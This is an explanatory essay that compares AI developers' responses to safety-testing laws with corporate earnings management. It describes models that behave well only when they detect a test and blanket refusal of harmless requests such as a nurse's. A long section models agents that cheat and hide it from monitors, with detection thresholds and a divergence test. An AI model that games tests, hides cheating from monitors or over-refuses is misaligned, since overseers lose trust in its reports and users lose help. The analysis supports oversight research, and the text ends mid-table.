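# Telling Substantive from Cosmetic Developer Responses to AI Safety Evaluation Mandates

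## What the mandates require and what would count as a real fix

By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had each passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to test those models for safety, report what they find, or submit to an audit. Such a requirement is an evaluation mandate. Results reported under a mandate can improve because the models behave better or because developers have learned to produce better results. Accounting researchers have studied a similar problem since at least the 1980s, because managers who must publish a company's profit can raise the figure without improving the company. Their methods may partly carry over to AI, but the researchers developed and tested them on company accounts, and applying them to safety results is still mostly a proposal.

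Suppose a developer runs a safety test 500 times, and in each run a tester asks the model for practical help in making a biological weapon. In spring the model gives usable help in 100 runs, or 20%. In autumn the developer reports usable help in 10 runs, or 2%. Luck does not explain a fall that large. Even if the test had only 50 runs, a model whose true rate was still 20% would give at most one harmful answer in about one of every five thousand such tests.

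Several other things could explain the better test result. The developer may have trained the model further, so that it now declines harmful requests however people word them. It may have trained the model to refuse nearly anything that mentions a pathogen, even a nurse's question about storing vaccines. It may have left the model alone and changed the test, by dropping the prompts that most often drew harmful answers, grading more leniently, or testing five versions of the model and reporting the best one. The test prompts may have ended up in the training data, so that the model had seen them before the test. The model may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Or the developer may have added a second program that blocks most of the model's harmful answers before they reach the user.

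Any of these could produce the same 2%, but the results would be very different when someone outside the laboratory makes the same request. Whether a regulator would notice the difference depends on what the developer has to hand over.

### What the laws ask for

*California SB 53* (2025), the first of the American laws to take effect, has been in force since January 2026. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident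 must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

The statute lets the company define the thresholds at which a capability becomes worrying, pick the tests and write the summary. It doesn't list any tests or set a score that a model must reach. A California State Assembly committee described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that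 fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework. Because a company can be penalized for departing from its own framework, it has some reason to write one that is easy to comply with.

New York's law is close to a copy of California's. The governor first signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps California's main definitions and its published frameworks. It gives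 developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services add reporting requirements by regulation. That power may matter more than the rest of the text, since the office could use it to ask for particular results in a particular form.

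*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and identifies the added requirement of a yearly independent audit as the difference from the other two states' laws. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, draws the same contrast and extends it to parts of the EU's rules, which also rely on developers' own reports about themselves. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027. From January 2028, they must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the result of the audit.

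The Act requires auditors to examine compliance with only one of its sections, the one on frameworks and reports. They describe whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are, but they don't have to test the model. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor might reasonably want to check whether the 2% is true. However, the Illinois General Assembly granted auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work and did not mention access to the model itself. No one will know how auditors interpret that phrase until 2028. Large developers must also publish their summaries in a machine-readable format, which may eventually help outsiders compare companies and years.

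The European Union has the most demanding mandate. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, to assess and reduce that risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, did not change that date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* sets out the new powers, which include requesting access to a model to evaluate it, requiring mitigations, fining a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and having a model withdrawn or recalled. The office intends to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and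 to use its stronger powers if those fail.

Most of the relevant companies meet their duties by signing a voluntary code of practice. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The group is small by design. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties.

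The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to setting a pass mark. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk, explain which risks it will accept, add a safety margin, and release a model only if the risks are acceptable. A model can fail, but only against criteria its developer wrote, at least until the AI Office objects to them.

The code is plainly stricter than the American laws about the evidence behind a reported figure. A signatory must give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, along with an account of how it ran and scored each evaluation and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. The office can ask for more samples. After release, the signatory must normally give independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations,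 and it may not train on their test runs without their permission. In the example of the fall from 20% to 2%, the full results would show if a set of prompts had been dropped, and the samples might show if the grader was lenient. But this evidence goes to the AI Office, and an outside researcher checking the same figure may have only a summary.

### What is left for a developer to manage

A developer under these mandates still makes most of the choices that determine a safety score. It decides which behaviours to test, which prompts to use, how hard its testers try to elicit those behaviours, who grades the answers, which version of the model to test, and whether the product's protective software is running during testing. In the three American states, it then writes the summary. It may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if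 it describes the kind of information it removed and why. It may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Two gaps in the mandates affect where evidence will turn up. The first concerns developers' use of their newest models inside the company, sometimes before anyone else can use them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 and the EU code both require some reporting on internal use, but neither specifies what a developer should disclose about it. The second gap is in the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can trigger a duty to report, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk.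 The same deception inside such an evaluation is a test result, which reaches the public through the developer's summary, if at all.

AI developers may steer their evaluation scores towards a target even when no law sets one. Accounting rules require listed companies to report their profits but set no minimum, yet managers steer profits towards targets that matter to other people. In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) examine firms with earnings near three such targets: the previous year's earnings, analysts' consensus forecast, and zero. For an AI developer, the equivalents might be the previous model's score, a competitor's score, or the threshold in its own framework.

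### How managers move earnings

A company's earnings differ from the cash it takes in. Accountants record a sale when the company makes it, even if the customer pays months later, and they record some losses before these happen. The gap between the two figures is called accruals:

earnings = cash flow from operations + accruals

Cohen and colleagues measure accruals by subtracting operating cash flow from earnings. Many accruals rest on estimates, which gives managers room to choose.

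Suppose a company sells goods for $10.0 million. By the end of the year, customers have paid $8.0 million and still owe $2.0 million. The company has paid $7.5 million in costs, including research, so its operating cash flow is $0.5 million. Its managers expect never to collect $0.3 million of what customers owe. Accruals are therefore $1.7 million ($2.0 million minus $0.3 million), and earnings are $2.2 million. (The example leaves out tax, depreciation and unsold stock.) Analysts have forecast earnings of $2.3 million, and the managers have several ways to make up the $0.1 million shortfall.

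| What the managers do | Cash flow ($m) | Accruals ($m) | Earnings ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Cut the estimate of unpaid bills from 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Put off 0.1 of useful research | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Negotiate a rent that is lower by 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Cutting the estimate of unpaid bills without new information about the customers is accrual-based earnings management, and it leaves the business itself unchanged. If the original estimate was right, the missing $0.1 million appears as a loss in a later year, which accountants call a reversal. To find such adjustments, researchers use statistical models to predict a company's normal accruals and treat the remainder, the discretionary accruals, as a possible sign of manipulation.

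Putting off the research is real earnings management. "Real" means only that the manipulation works through actual business decisions. The books stay accurate, but the company gives up some of its future prospects. For shareholders, this can be worse than a false estimate, which leaves the company's operations intact. Managers are fairly open about doing it. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, 80% of respondents said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value.

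The cheaper rent reflects honest performance, but its row in the table is identical to the row for postponed research. Splitting earnings into cash and accruals helps separate bookkeeping from operations, but not good operating decisions from bad ones. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* goes further and warns that this distinction can be difficult "even in principle", because an action that increases the firm's value may also make its managers' figures look better.

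Some cases straddle the line. The same chapter recounts how Bausch and Lomb's contact lens division shipped large quantities of lenses to its distributors less than two weeks before the end of the 1993 financial year. The lenses and deliveries were real, but employees had given certain distributors an unauthorised right to return the lenses, so the company should not have counted the shipments as sales that year. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the company had materially overstated its income. A company that pushes extra stock onto distributors without a secret right of return may break no accounting rule, but most accountants would still call it earnings management.

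### Four responses to a safety test

With those distinctions in hand, the possible stories behind the 2% fall into four kinds of response.

A repair makes the model behave better across the situations the test is meant to represent. The test's 500 prompts represent requests from anyone who might seek help with a biological weapon, in any language and with any cover story, and a repaired model declines those requests too. Repair is the clearest substantive response. Metric-driven behaviour change is a real change in behaviour that the developer makes to improve the score, but it also makes the model worse in ways the score doesn't measure. The model that turns away the nurse is an example. Score adjustment changes the reported result without a matching change in behaviour in use, for example through selective reporting or training on the test items. Test-conditional behaviour means that the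 model behaves better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use, whether or not the developer intended it.

| Response | In the test | In use | Accounting counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Less harmful help | Less harmful help, at no large hidden cost | Honest performance |
| Metric-driven behaviour change | Less harmful help | Less harmful help, and less useful help as well | Real earnings management |
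| Score adjustment | Better reported result | No matching change | Accrual-based earnings management |
| Test-conditional behaviour | Less harmful help | Little or no improvement | None that is close |

Test-conditional behaviour has no close counterpart in bookkeeping, because a set of accounts does not change when an auditor opens it. A car engine that runs clean only on the test bench is a better comparison.

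The match with accounting is also weaker than the table suggests. Accounting researchers can subtract cash flow from earnings and look for manipulation in the remainder. Cash flow is comparatively firm because an auditor can check the bank balance. Nobody has an equally firm figure for how an AI model behaves across millions of conversations in use, so researchers can't isolate the managed part of a safety score by simple subtraction. A fall of 18 points may also have several causes. For example, ten points could come from better training, five from indiscriminate refusals and three from retiring some awkward prompts.

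Metric-driven behaviour change is probably the response that the mandates do least to discourage. A recital in the EU code addresses the problem by encouraging developers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and it acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort than blunter methods. But this is only an encouragement in the preamble. The three state laws don't require developers to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a developer that used blunter methods could comply with all three and report an excellent score.

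### Effect and intent

Accountants usually include motive in their definition of earnings management. *Earnings management* defines it as steps that managers take to get reporting outcomes that benefit them. For AI it is more useful to ask about effects first, because a misleading result can easily occur without any intent to mislead. Test questions circulate on the public internet, and a developer that collects training text there can end up training on a test without anyone having decided to. A developer that rewards good conduct in artificial settings may teach the model to behave well only in such settings, and researchers have evidence that some models can tell when they are in one. Nobody has cheated in either case, but the 2% is still a poor guide to how the model will behave with users.

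A change in measurement is a reason to ask questions, but it can have an innocent explanation. A developer may retire a test because the grader was faulty, and the new score may be more accurate than the old one. The accounting scholar William Beaver, whose views the textbook chapter discusses, similarly suggested that managers sometimes use their discretion over earnings to pass private information on to investors.

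Metric-driven behaviour change is the difficult case because its definition does include a purpose. A safety team that sincerely believes a model should refuse all questions about pathogens will produce the same model as a team that only wants a low score. An outsider will rarely learn which motive the team had, but can check for a loss of usefulness by sending the model harmless questions and counting the refusals.

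Motive matters more when a regulator is considering penalties. California's ban on misleading claims exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, as do New York's and Illinois's. A developer that publishes the 2% without knowing, or having reason to suspect, that its model behaves differently outside tests has probably broken none of these laws. A regulator therefore needs to know what the developer's staff believed when deciding whether to fine it, but not when deciding whether the model is safe enough to use, which depends on what the model does.

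### Filters outside the model

The remaining explanation for the 2% is the second program, a filter between the model and the user that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. In the example, the model still writes 100 harmful answers in 500 runs. The filter blocks 90 of them, and 10 reach the user. The user therefore sees a harmful answer in 2% of runs, while the model writes one in 20%, the same rate as in spring.

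The European Commission's code lists filtering inputs and outputs as one example of a safety mitigation and changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse, as a separate one. Both can be good protection. For people who reach the model only through the developer's app, a filter that stops nine in ten harmful answers removes nine tenths of the danger. Improving a filter, which a developer can often do without retraining the model, is therefore not a cosmetic response.

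The filter protects only while it stands between the model and the person asking. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run it without the filter, and so can a thief who copies them. The developer's own staff may work with an unfiltered version, which is one reason internal use matters in these laws. An attacker may also get past the filter by writing in code or splitting a request into innocent-looking pieces, and the model will then help as readily as before. A repaired model would still decline in most of these situations, although someone with the weights can try to train the refusals away.

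A filter is a substantive measure, but it does not repair the model. If it cuts the share of harmful answers reaching users from 20% to 2%, the developer can truthfully report that drop, but not as a change in the model's own behaviour, because the model's rate is still 20%. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office a comparison of the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited", which means, roughly, after skilled testers have drawn out as much as the model can do. That comparison should reveal the 20%. The three state laws require a summary of results but not a separate figure for the unfiltered model, so a developer there can publish the 2% alone, provided it does not mislead readers about which rate it measured.

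## Theory: when an incentive produces repair and when it produces a better score

A developer that wants to report 2% instead of 20% can repair its model or find an easier way to lower the number. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly among teachers, employees and company managers. In 2026, researchers published similar theoretical models of AI developers and of AI systems in training. All these theoretical models work out how people or systems would behave if they responded to rewards in a particular way. The accounting models have some support from company data, but the ones about AI rest almost entirely on proofs and simulations.

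### Tests that cover only part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. In the standard economic model of the time, an employee had a single task, so paying more for results led to more work. The paper's model gives the employee several tasks, some of which the employer can measure well and others badly or not at all.

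The tasks then compete for the employee's attention. Suppose an hour of teaching takes the same effort whether it goes to basic skills or curiosity. Even a small bonus for test results will lead a teacher who cares only about pay and effort to spend every hour on basic skills. If the school needs both, it may do better to pay a flat salary, even though it can measure basic skills well and teachers would respond to the bonus. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure.

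There is some justification for the lack of a required score in the American state laws, although it looks like a weakness. If a state fined developers for each point their models scored on harmful help and ignored refusals of harmless requests, it would give them an incentive to make models that refuse nearly everything. Leaving out a required score weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because developers still compete to beat each other's scores.

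Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies may be more useful to a regulator. An employer can restrict activities that compete with the neglected task, or assign easily measured and hard-to-measure work to different people. It can also look for a way to measure the neglected task. For an AI model, that could mean asking the nurse's question about storing vaccines and counting how often the model refuses to answer.

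### When a shortcut beats the honest route

Measuring more things helps only if the new measures favour honest work. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when they do. In its main example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks and decides how much each counts. Studying raises both marks, while cheating in the test or copying homework raises only the mark for that piece of work.

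Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of a student's two marks, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to one mark and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the other. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone. But to match an hour of studying on both marks, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore make studying the student's best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could match an hour of studying in 48 minutes, and no weighting would make studying the best choice.

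Written as a condition, the teacher can induce studying only if

(points from studying ÷ points from cheating, for the test) + (points from studying ÷ points from copying, for homework) ≥ 1

The sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33, with the first set of numbers and 2/5 + 2/5, or 0.8, with the second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if some scoring rule that never lowers the score for a better mark can induce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too.

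Nobody has measured these exchange rates for an AI developer, but the reasoning suggests which extra tests are worth having. Suppose the developer and an outside evaluator each run their own test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Training on the developer's prompts improves one score, while a repair improves both, so the second test makes repair relatively more attractive. Blanket refusal also improves both scores. If it takes less effort than a repair, more tests of the same kind will not change the developer's choice. The regulator would need a measure that refusing does not improve, such as the share of harmless medical questions the model answers.

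Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the student always wants a higher mark and that the teacher knows how effort turns into marks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this by modeling people who only want a reasonably high chance of passing and may not fully understand the rule. This probably describes a developer trying to stay below a risk threshold better than one competing for first place.

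### Tighter rules can shift the manipulation

A regulator that closes one shortcut may make another more attractive. *Economic Effects of Tightening Accounting Standards to Restrict Earnings Management* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2005) models this effect in accounting. Investors in the model know that managers inflate earnings, so they partly discount what managers report. Tighter standards leave less room for bookkeeping tricks, so reported earnings become more informative and the share price responds more strongly to them. Managers then gain more from each extra dollar of reported earnings, so they do more real earnings management, which means changing business decisions to raise that figure.

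Something similar could happen with safety scores. If an independent auditor confirmed that a developer had counted its 2% correctly, customers would trust the figure more. The developer would then have more to gain from reaching 2% by any method the auditor accepts, including blanket refusal.

*Real versus accounting earnings management* (Krapp, Schultze and Weiler, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the stock market. In the model, a manager earns a bonus on each year's reported profit and can make an investment in the first year that pays off only in the second. Loose accounting rules let the manager report part of the payoff early, which is manipulation but also gives the manager a reason to invest. Tight rules delay the credit, so the manager invests less. For AI, the closest parallel might be slow safety research that improves later models but doesn't raise this year's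 score.

Ewert and Wagenhofer's *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality* models a manager, an auditor and an enforcement agency. In the model, overly strong enforcement can reduce both the firm's value and the quality of its financial reports, even if enforcement itself costs nothing.

*Information versus Investment* (Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina, 2022) tries to quantify the trade-off by fitting a model of managers' choices to data on American companies, including cases where companies had to correct published earnings. In a simulation of rules strict enough to stop misreporting completely, managers distorted long-term investment instead, earnings became less informative, and average firm value fell by 5.7%. But even these rules raised overall welfare by about 0.1%, and the best level of regulation for society in the model was higher than the level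 estimated from the data, so the results are weak support for lax rules.

All these results depend on what each kind of manipulation costs. Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, tested this directly and found that managers trade off the two methods according to their relative costs. A summary by Zang's university, HKUST (2013), gives the details. The sample covered 6,680 firm-years between 1987 and 2008 in which firms had just met or beaten an earnings target. Firms leaned towards real earnings management when regulators watched their accounting closely, as after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, or when they had already manipulated accruals in earlier periods. They leaned towards manipulating accruals when their finances or competitive position were weak.

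A company has to cut its research spending before the year ends, but it can still adjust the accounting estimates behind its accruals afterwards, when it knows how far short it is. Zang found that managers manipulated accruals more when the real measures had raised earnings by less than they needed, and less when those measures had raised earnings by too much.

AI developers similarly train the model first and only later choose which version to test, which prompts to count and which results to publish. If they behave like Zang's managers, score adjustment should be most common when training leaves a model just short of a target. Zang's findings also suggest that metric-driven behaviour change should become more common as regulators demand more evidence behind each figure, because that evidence makes score adjustment riskier but does little to expose a model that refuses too much. No one has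 tested either prediction on AI developers. Testing the first would require records of the versions and results that developers chose not to report.

### Specialising without seeing the questions

Developers often promise to keep test questions out of their training data, but they can still train for the subjects they expect the test to cover. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a developer that never sees a test question but knows which tasks the evaluator will score. If the evaluator tests whether a model helps with biological weapons or hacking, but not whether it gives dangerous advice to a user in crisis, a developer with limited resources will work on the first two problems.

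The improvement on the tested tasks is real and carries over to new questions, so a held-out test on the same subjects would not detect a problem. The harm is to tasks that no test covers, which makes this a form of metric-driven behaviour change even though no one has cheated. Truong and colleagues prove that an evaluator who publishes a fixed, incomplete list of tasks cannot rule this out. For any such list, there is some possible missing task that matters to society and that the developer has no reason to work on.

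The proposed solution is to draw the test at random from a private collection. In the simplest version, the evaluator scores a single task. The developer doesn't know which one, so its best strategy is to train for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each seems. This can produce improvement even on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer thinks they might be tested. It fails if the developer correctly guesses that the collection is narrow. This guessing problem hardly arises under California's law, because the developer picks the tests itself.

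Scoring one task also gives a very noisy result. Scoring more reduces the noise, but each round then reveals more about what the evaluator cares about. With N possible tasks and k scored in each round, Truong and colleagues find that after t rounds the upper limit on the loss to society has reached a fraction kt/(kt + N) of its maximum. For 400 possible tasks and 4 per round, that is about 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Kleinberg and Raghavan similarly expected people to work out secret scoring rules by watching the decisions. Truong and colleagues argue that the evaluator must keep finding gaps in its collection, for example from reports of harm in use, and adding tasks to fill them.

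They tried the idea on simulated developers, using a set of skills estimated from the results of 48 AI models on a question-answering benchmark. Well-informed developers who faced random tests came close to the best outcome for society, but those who faced fixed published tests did not. The experiment used no data on real developers' decisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market of AI companies, customers, funders and regulators. In that simulation, keeping tests private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to investigate. Another drawback of private tests is that the public can't easily check them.

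### When training penalises the cheating it detects

The models above describe people and companies. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI system during reinforcement learning, a training method in which the system tries many behaviours and the training process strengthens the ones that earn reward. Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, compares this to natural selection.

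In his model, an agent is an AI system working through tasks on its own, and cheating means getting the reward for a task without doing it. A monitor, often another AI model, inspects the agent's work for cheating. Hidden cheating is cheating that the monitor detects less often than open cheating, whether or not the agent intends to hide it. A patch is a change in what training rewards, which the developer makes after discovering a failure.

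Some of the tasks are impossible to solve honestly, which is realistic. Hochberg notes that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI used in July 2026. On each task the agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat secretly, or report that it cannot solve the task.

A completed task earns a reward of 1. For illustration, let the monitor detect open cheating with probability 0.9 and hidden cheating with probability 0.2. Let cheating cost the agent 0.05, hiding it another 0.05, and honest work 0.10. The agent's average payoffs under Hochberg's three patches are then:

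| What the agent does | No patch | Penalty for detected cheating | No reward for any cheating | Penalty, plus 0.80 for an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly, solvable task | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Works honestly, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheats in a hidden way | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| Correctly reports an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

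Without a patch, open cheating earns the most on every task. The penalty withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating, so open cheating earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, and hidden cheating earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.70. On solvable tasks, honest work now earns the most, so the penalty has worked. On unsolvable tasks, honest work earns nothing, so training pushes the agent from open to hidden cheating.

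Two conditions determine this outcome. Write dO and dK for the probabilities that the monitor detects open and hidden cheating, k for the cost of cheating and c for the extra cost of hiding it. Hidden cheating pays more than open cheating when

dO − dK > c

In the example 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, far more than 0.05. When this condition holds, the penalty removes cheating from unsolvable tasks only if

dK > 1 − c − k

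The monitor detects 20% of hidden cheating but would have to detect more than 90%. It would also have to detect more than 95% of open cheating, or open cheating would still have a slightly higher expected reward than giving up. Hochberg's own example uses smaller deductions, 0.01 for cheating and 0.02 for hiding it, so the monitor would need to detect more than 97% of hidden cheating in that case.

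An agent may not know which tasks it can solve. If it puts the chance that a task is unsolvable at w, honest work earns 0.90 × (1 − w) on average, which is less than the 0.70 from hidden cheating when w exceeds about 22%. The agent will therefore also cheat covertly on solvable tasks it is unsure about, and will do so more often the worse it is at judging its own chances.

When detection is unreliable, a penalty must be large to deter hidden cheating. Suppose the agent also incurs a penalty each time the monitor flags it. If the monitor detects 20% of hidden cheating, the penalty must exceed 0.70 ÷ 0.2, or 3.5 times the reward for a whole task, to remove the incentive for hidden cheating on unsolvable tasks. If the monitor also wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the penalty must exceed about 4.7 times the reward. If it flags honest work as often as hidden cheating, no penalty is large enough.

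### Removing the reward, or paying for honesty

The developer can instead repair the flaw in the task that made cheating possible, so that cheating earns no reward whether or not it is detected. The agent then gains nothing by hiding its cheating, since hiding takes effort and protects no reward. This is the most reliable of the three patches in Hochberg's model, but the developer has to find the flaw first. If the developer finds flaws only through its monitor, repairing them may still favour cheating that the monitor misses.

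Another option is to keep the penalty and also reward the agent for reporting that it cannot solve a task. This reward must exceed what the agent gets from hidden cheating, which is 0.70 in the example. At 0.80, the agent does better by reporting honestly than by cheating when it knows a task is unsolvable. According to Hochberg, OpenAI has announced a similar approach, in which graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task.

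An agent may give up too easily if it is rewarded for reporting that a task is unsolvable. If the developer never checks the reports, the agent earns the most by reporting any task it thinks has more than an 11% chance of being unsolvable. If the developer checks half of them and gives no reward for false ones, reporting becomes risky for an unsure agent, and hidden cheating earns the most on tasks with a 22% to 75% chance of being unsolvable. If the developer checks about 16%, hidden cheating is never the agent's best option, though the agent will still give up on some tasks it could have solved. But the developer can't work out the right percentage without knowing how much hidden cheating its monitor misses.

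Hochberg also simulated small neural networks, using the payoffs assumed in his model. When the developer introduced the penalty and the reward for reports together, hidden cheating still prevailed on unsolvable tasks in 50 of 100 runs. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting. Neither the experiments he reviews nor his own reanalysis of published training runs measured the detection rates and costs that the conditions require, so the conditions remain untested on large language models. Hochberg reports that OpenAI takes the risk of hidden cheating seriously enough to leave training rewards unchanged for samples that its misalignment monitors flag.

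### The divergence test

Suppose the agent in the example works through 1,000 tasks, 300 of them unsolvable, and can tell which are which. Before the patch, it cheats openly on all 1,000 tasks, and the monitor flags 900. After the penalty, it works honestly on the 700 solvable tasks and hides its cheating on the other 300, of which the monitor flags 60. The developer sees flags fall from 90% to 6% of tasks, but the agent still cheats on 30%.

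Hochberg proposes checking such a result with an independent monitor, one that the developer uses neither in training nor in choosing which version to release. If the independent monitor detects hidden cheating with probability d'K, the difference between the shares of tasks that the two monitors flag should be

(d'K − dK) × κ

where κ is the share of tasks on which the agent cheats in a hidden way. If d'K is 0.7, the independent monitor flags 210 of the 1,000 tasks and the training monitor flags 60. The difference is 15 percentage points, or (0.7 − 0.2) × 0.30. If the penalty had really ended the cheating, κ would be zero and so would the expected difference.

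This makes the comparison a divergence test, and its power depends on how common hidden cheating is. With these detection rates, Hochberg's formula gives a required sample of about 50 tasks for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. If hidden cheating occurs on only 1% of tasks, the required sample rises to about 1,500. The formula assumes that both monitors read the same randomly chosen tasks, that their errors are independent, and that open cheating has disappeared.

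A clear difference between the monitors is evidence of hidden cheating, but agreement between them doesn't show that the cheating has stopped. If the independent monitor misses everything the training monitor misses, d'K equals dK however much cheating remains. A system that behaves differently when it detects a check can also defeat the test.

Even a clear difference between the monitors is weak evidence unless someone has calibrated them. Hochberg assumes that both detect open cheating equally often and that neither flags honest work. If the independent monitor wrongly flagged 5% of honest work and the training monitor flagged none, they would differ by 5 points even if the agent never cheated. To rule this out, the developer or an auditor would have to test both monitors on tasks where they already know whether the agent cheated. A difference also does not show that the patch caused the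 hiding, because hiding can arise without any monitor.

Hidden cheating resembles score adjustment in its effect, because the measured rate improves more than the behaviour does. But the developer may only have trained against its own monitor, and may believe it has repaired the model.

Hochberg's equations describe a trained system answering to its developer. Applying them to a developer answering to a regulator is only an analogy, because a company can plan ahead, its employees can talk to journalists, and a scandal may hurt it far more than losing one reward would. Still, the comparison suggests that fines alone are a weak tool when inspectors miss most of the manipulation. California's capped fines are also small beside the revenue of the companies that would pay them. To remove the reward for manipulation, a regulator could rely on tests that the developer has neither chosen nor seen,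 so that the developer would gain nothing by managing its own score. To reward honest reports, the regulator could treat a developer that discloses a failed test more leniently than one whose failure an inspector discovers.

### What each response should leave behind

The table below lists predictions about what an observer should look for after a score improves. They follow from the definitions of the four responses and the reasoning above, but researchers have not tested them as a set on AI data.

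No single column is enough to identify a repair. A held-out test can expose training on the test items, but a model that refuses everything will pass it, and so may a model that recognises it as a test. Harmful side effects help to identify blanket refusal. To detect narrow specialisation, the observer has to test behaviour that the developer did not expect anyone to test. If a model behaves well on every test but not otherwise, only evidence from ordinary use can distinguish this from a repair.

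A gain that lasts is weaker evidence of real improvement for AI safety scores than for company accounts. Inflated accruals tend to reverse, but an inflated safety score need not. A developer can leave out the same awkward prompts every year, and the score will fall only when someone changes the test. An early check can also miss cheating that develops later. In one of Hochberg's simulations, honest work became nearly universal after the penalty, but hidden cheating took over later in training.

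| Response | Held-out scores | Untested behaviour | Side costs | Later models | Behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Improve about as much as the reported score | Improves in related situations | Small | Gain survives new tests and further training | Improves |
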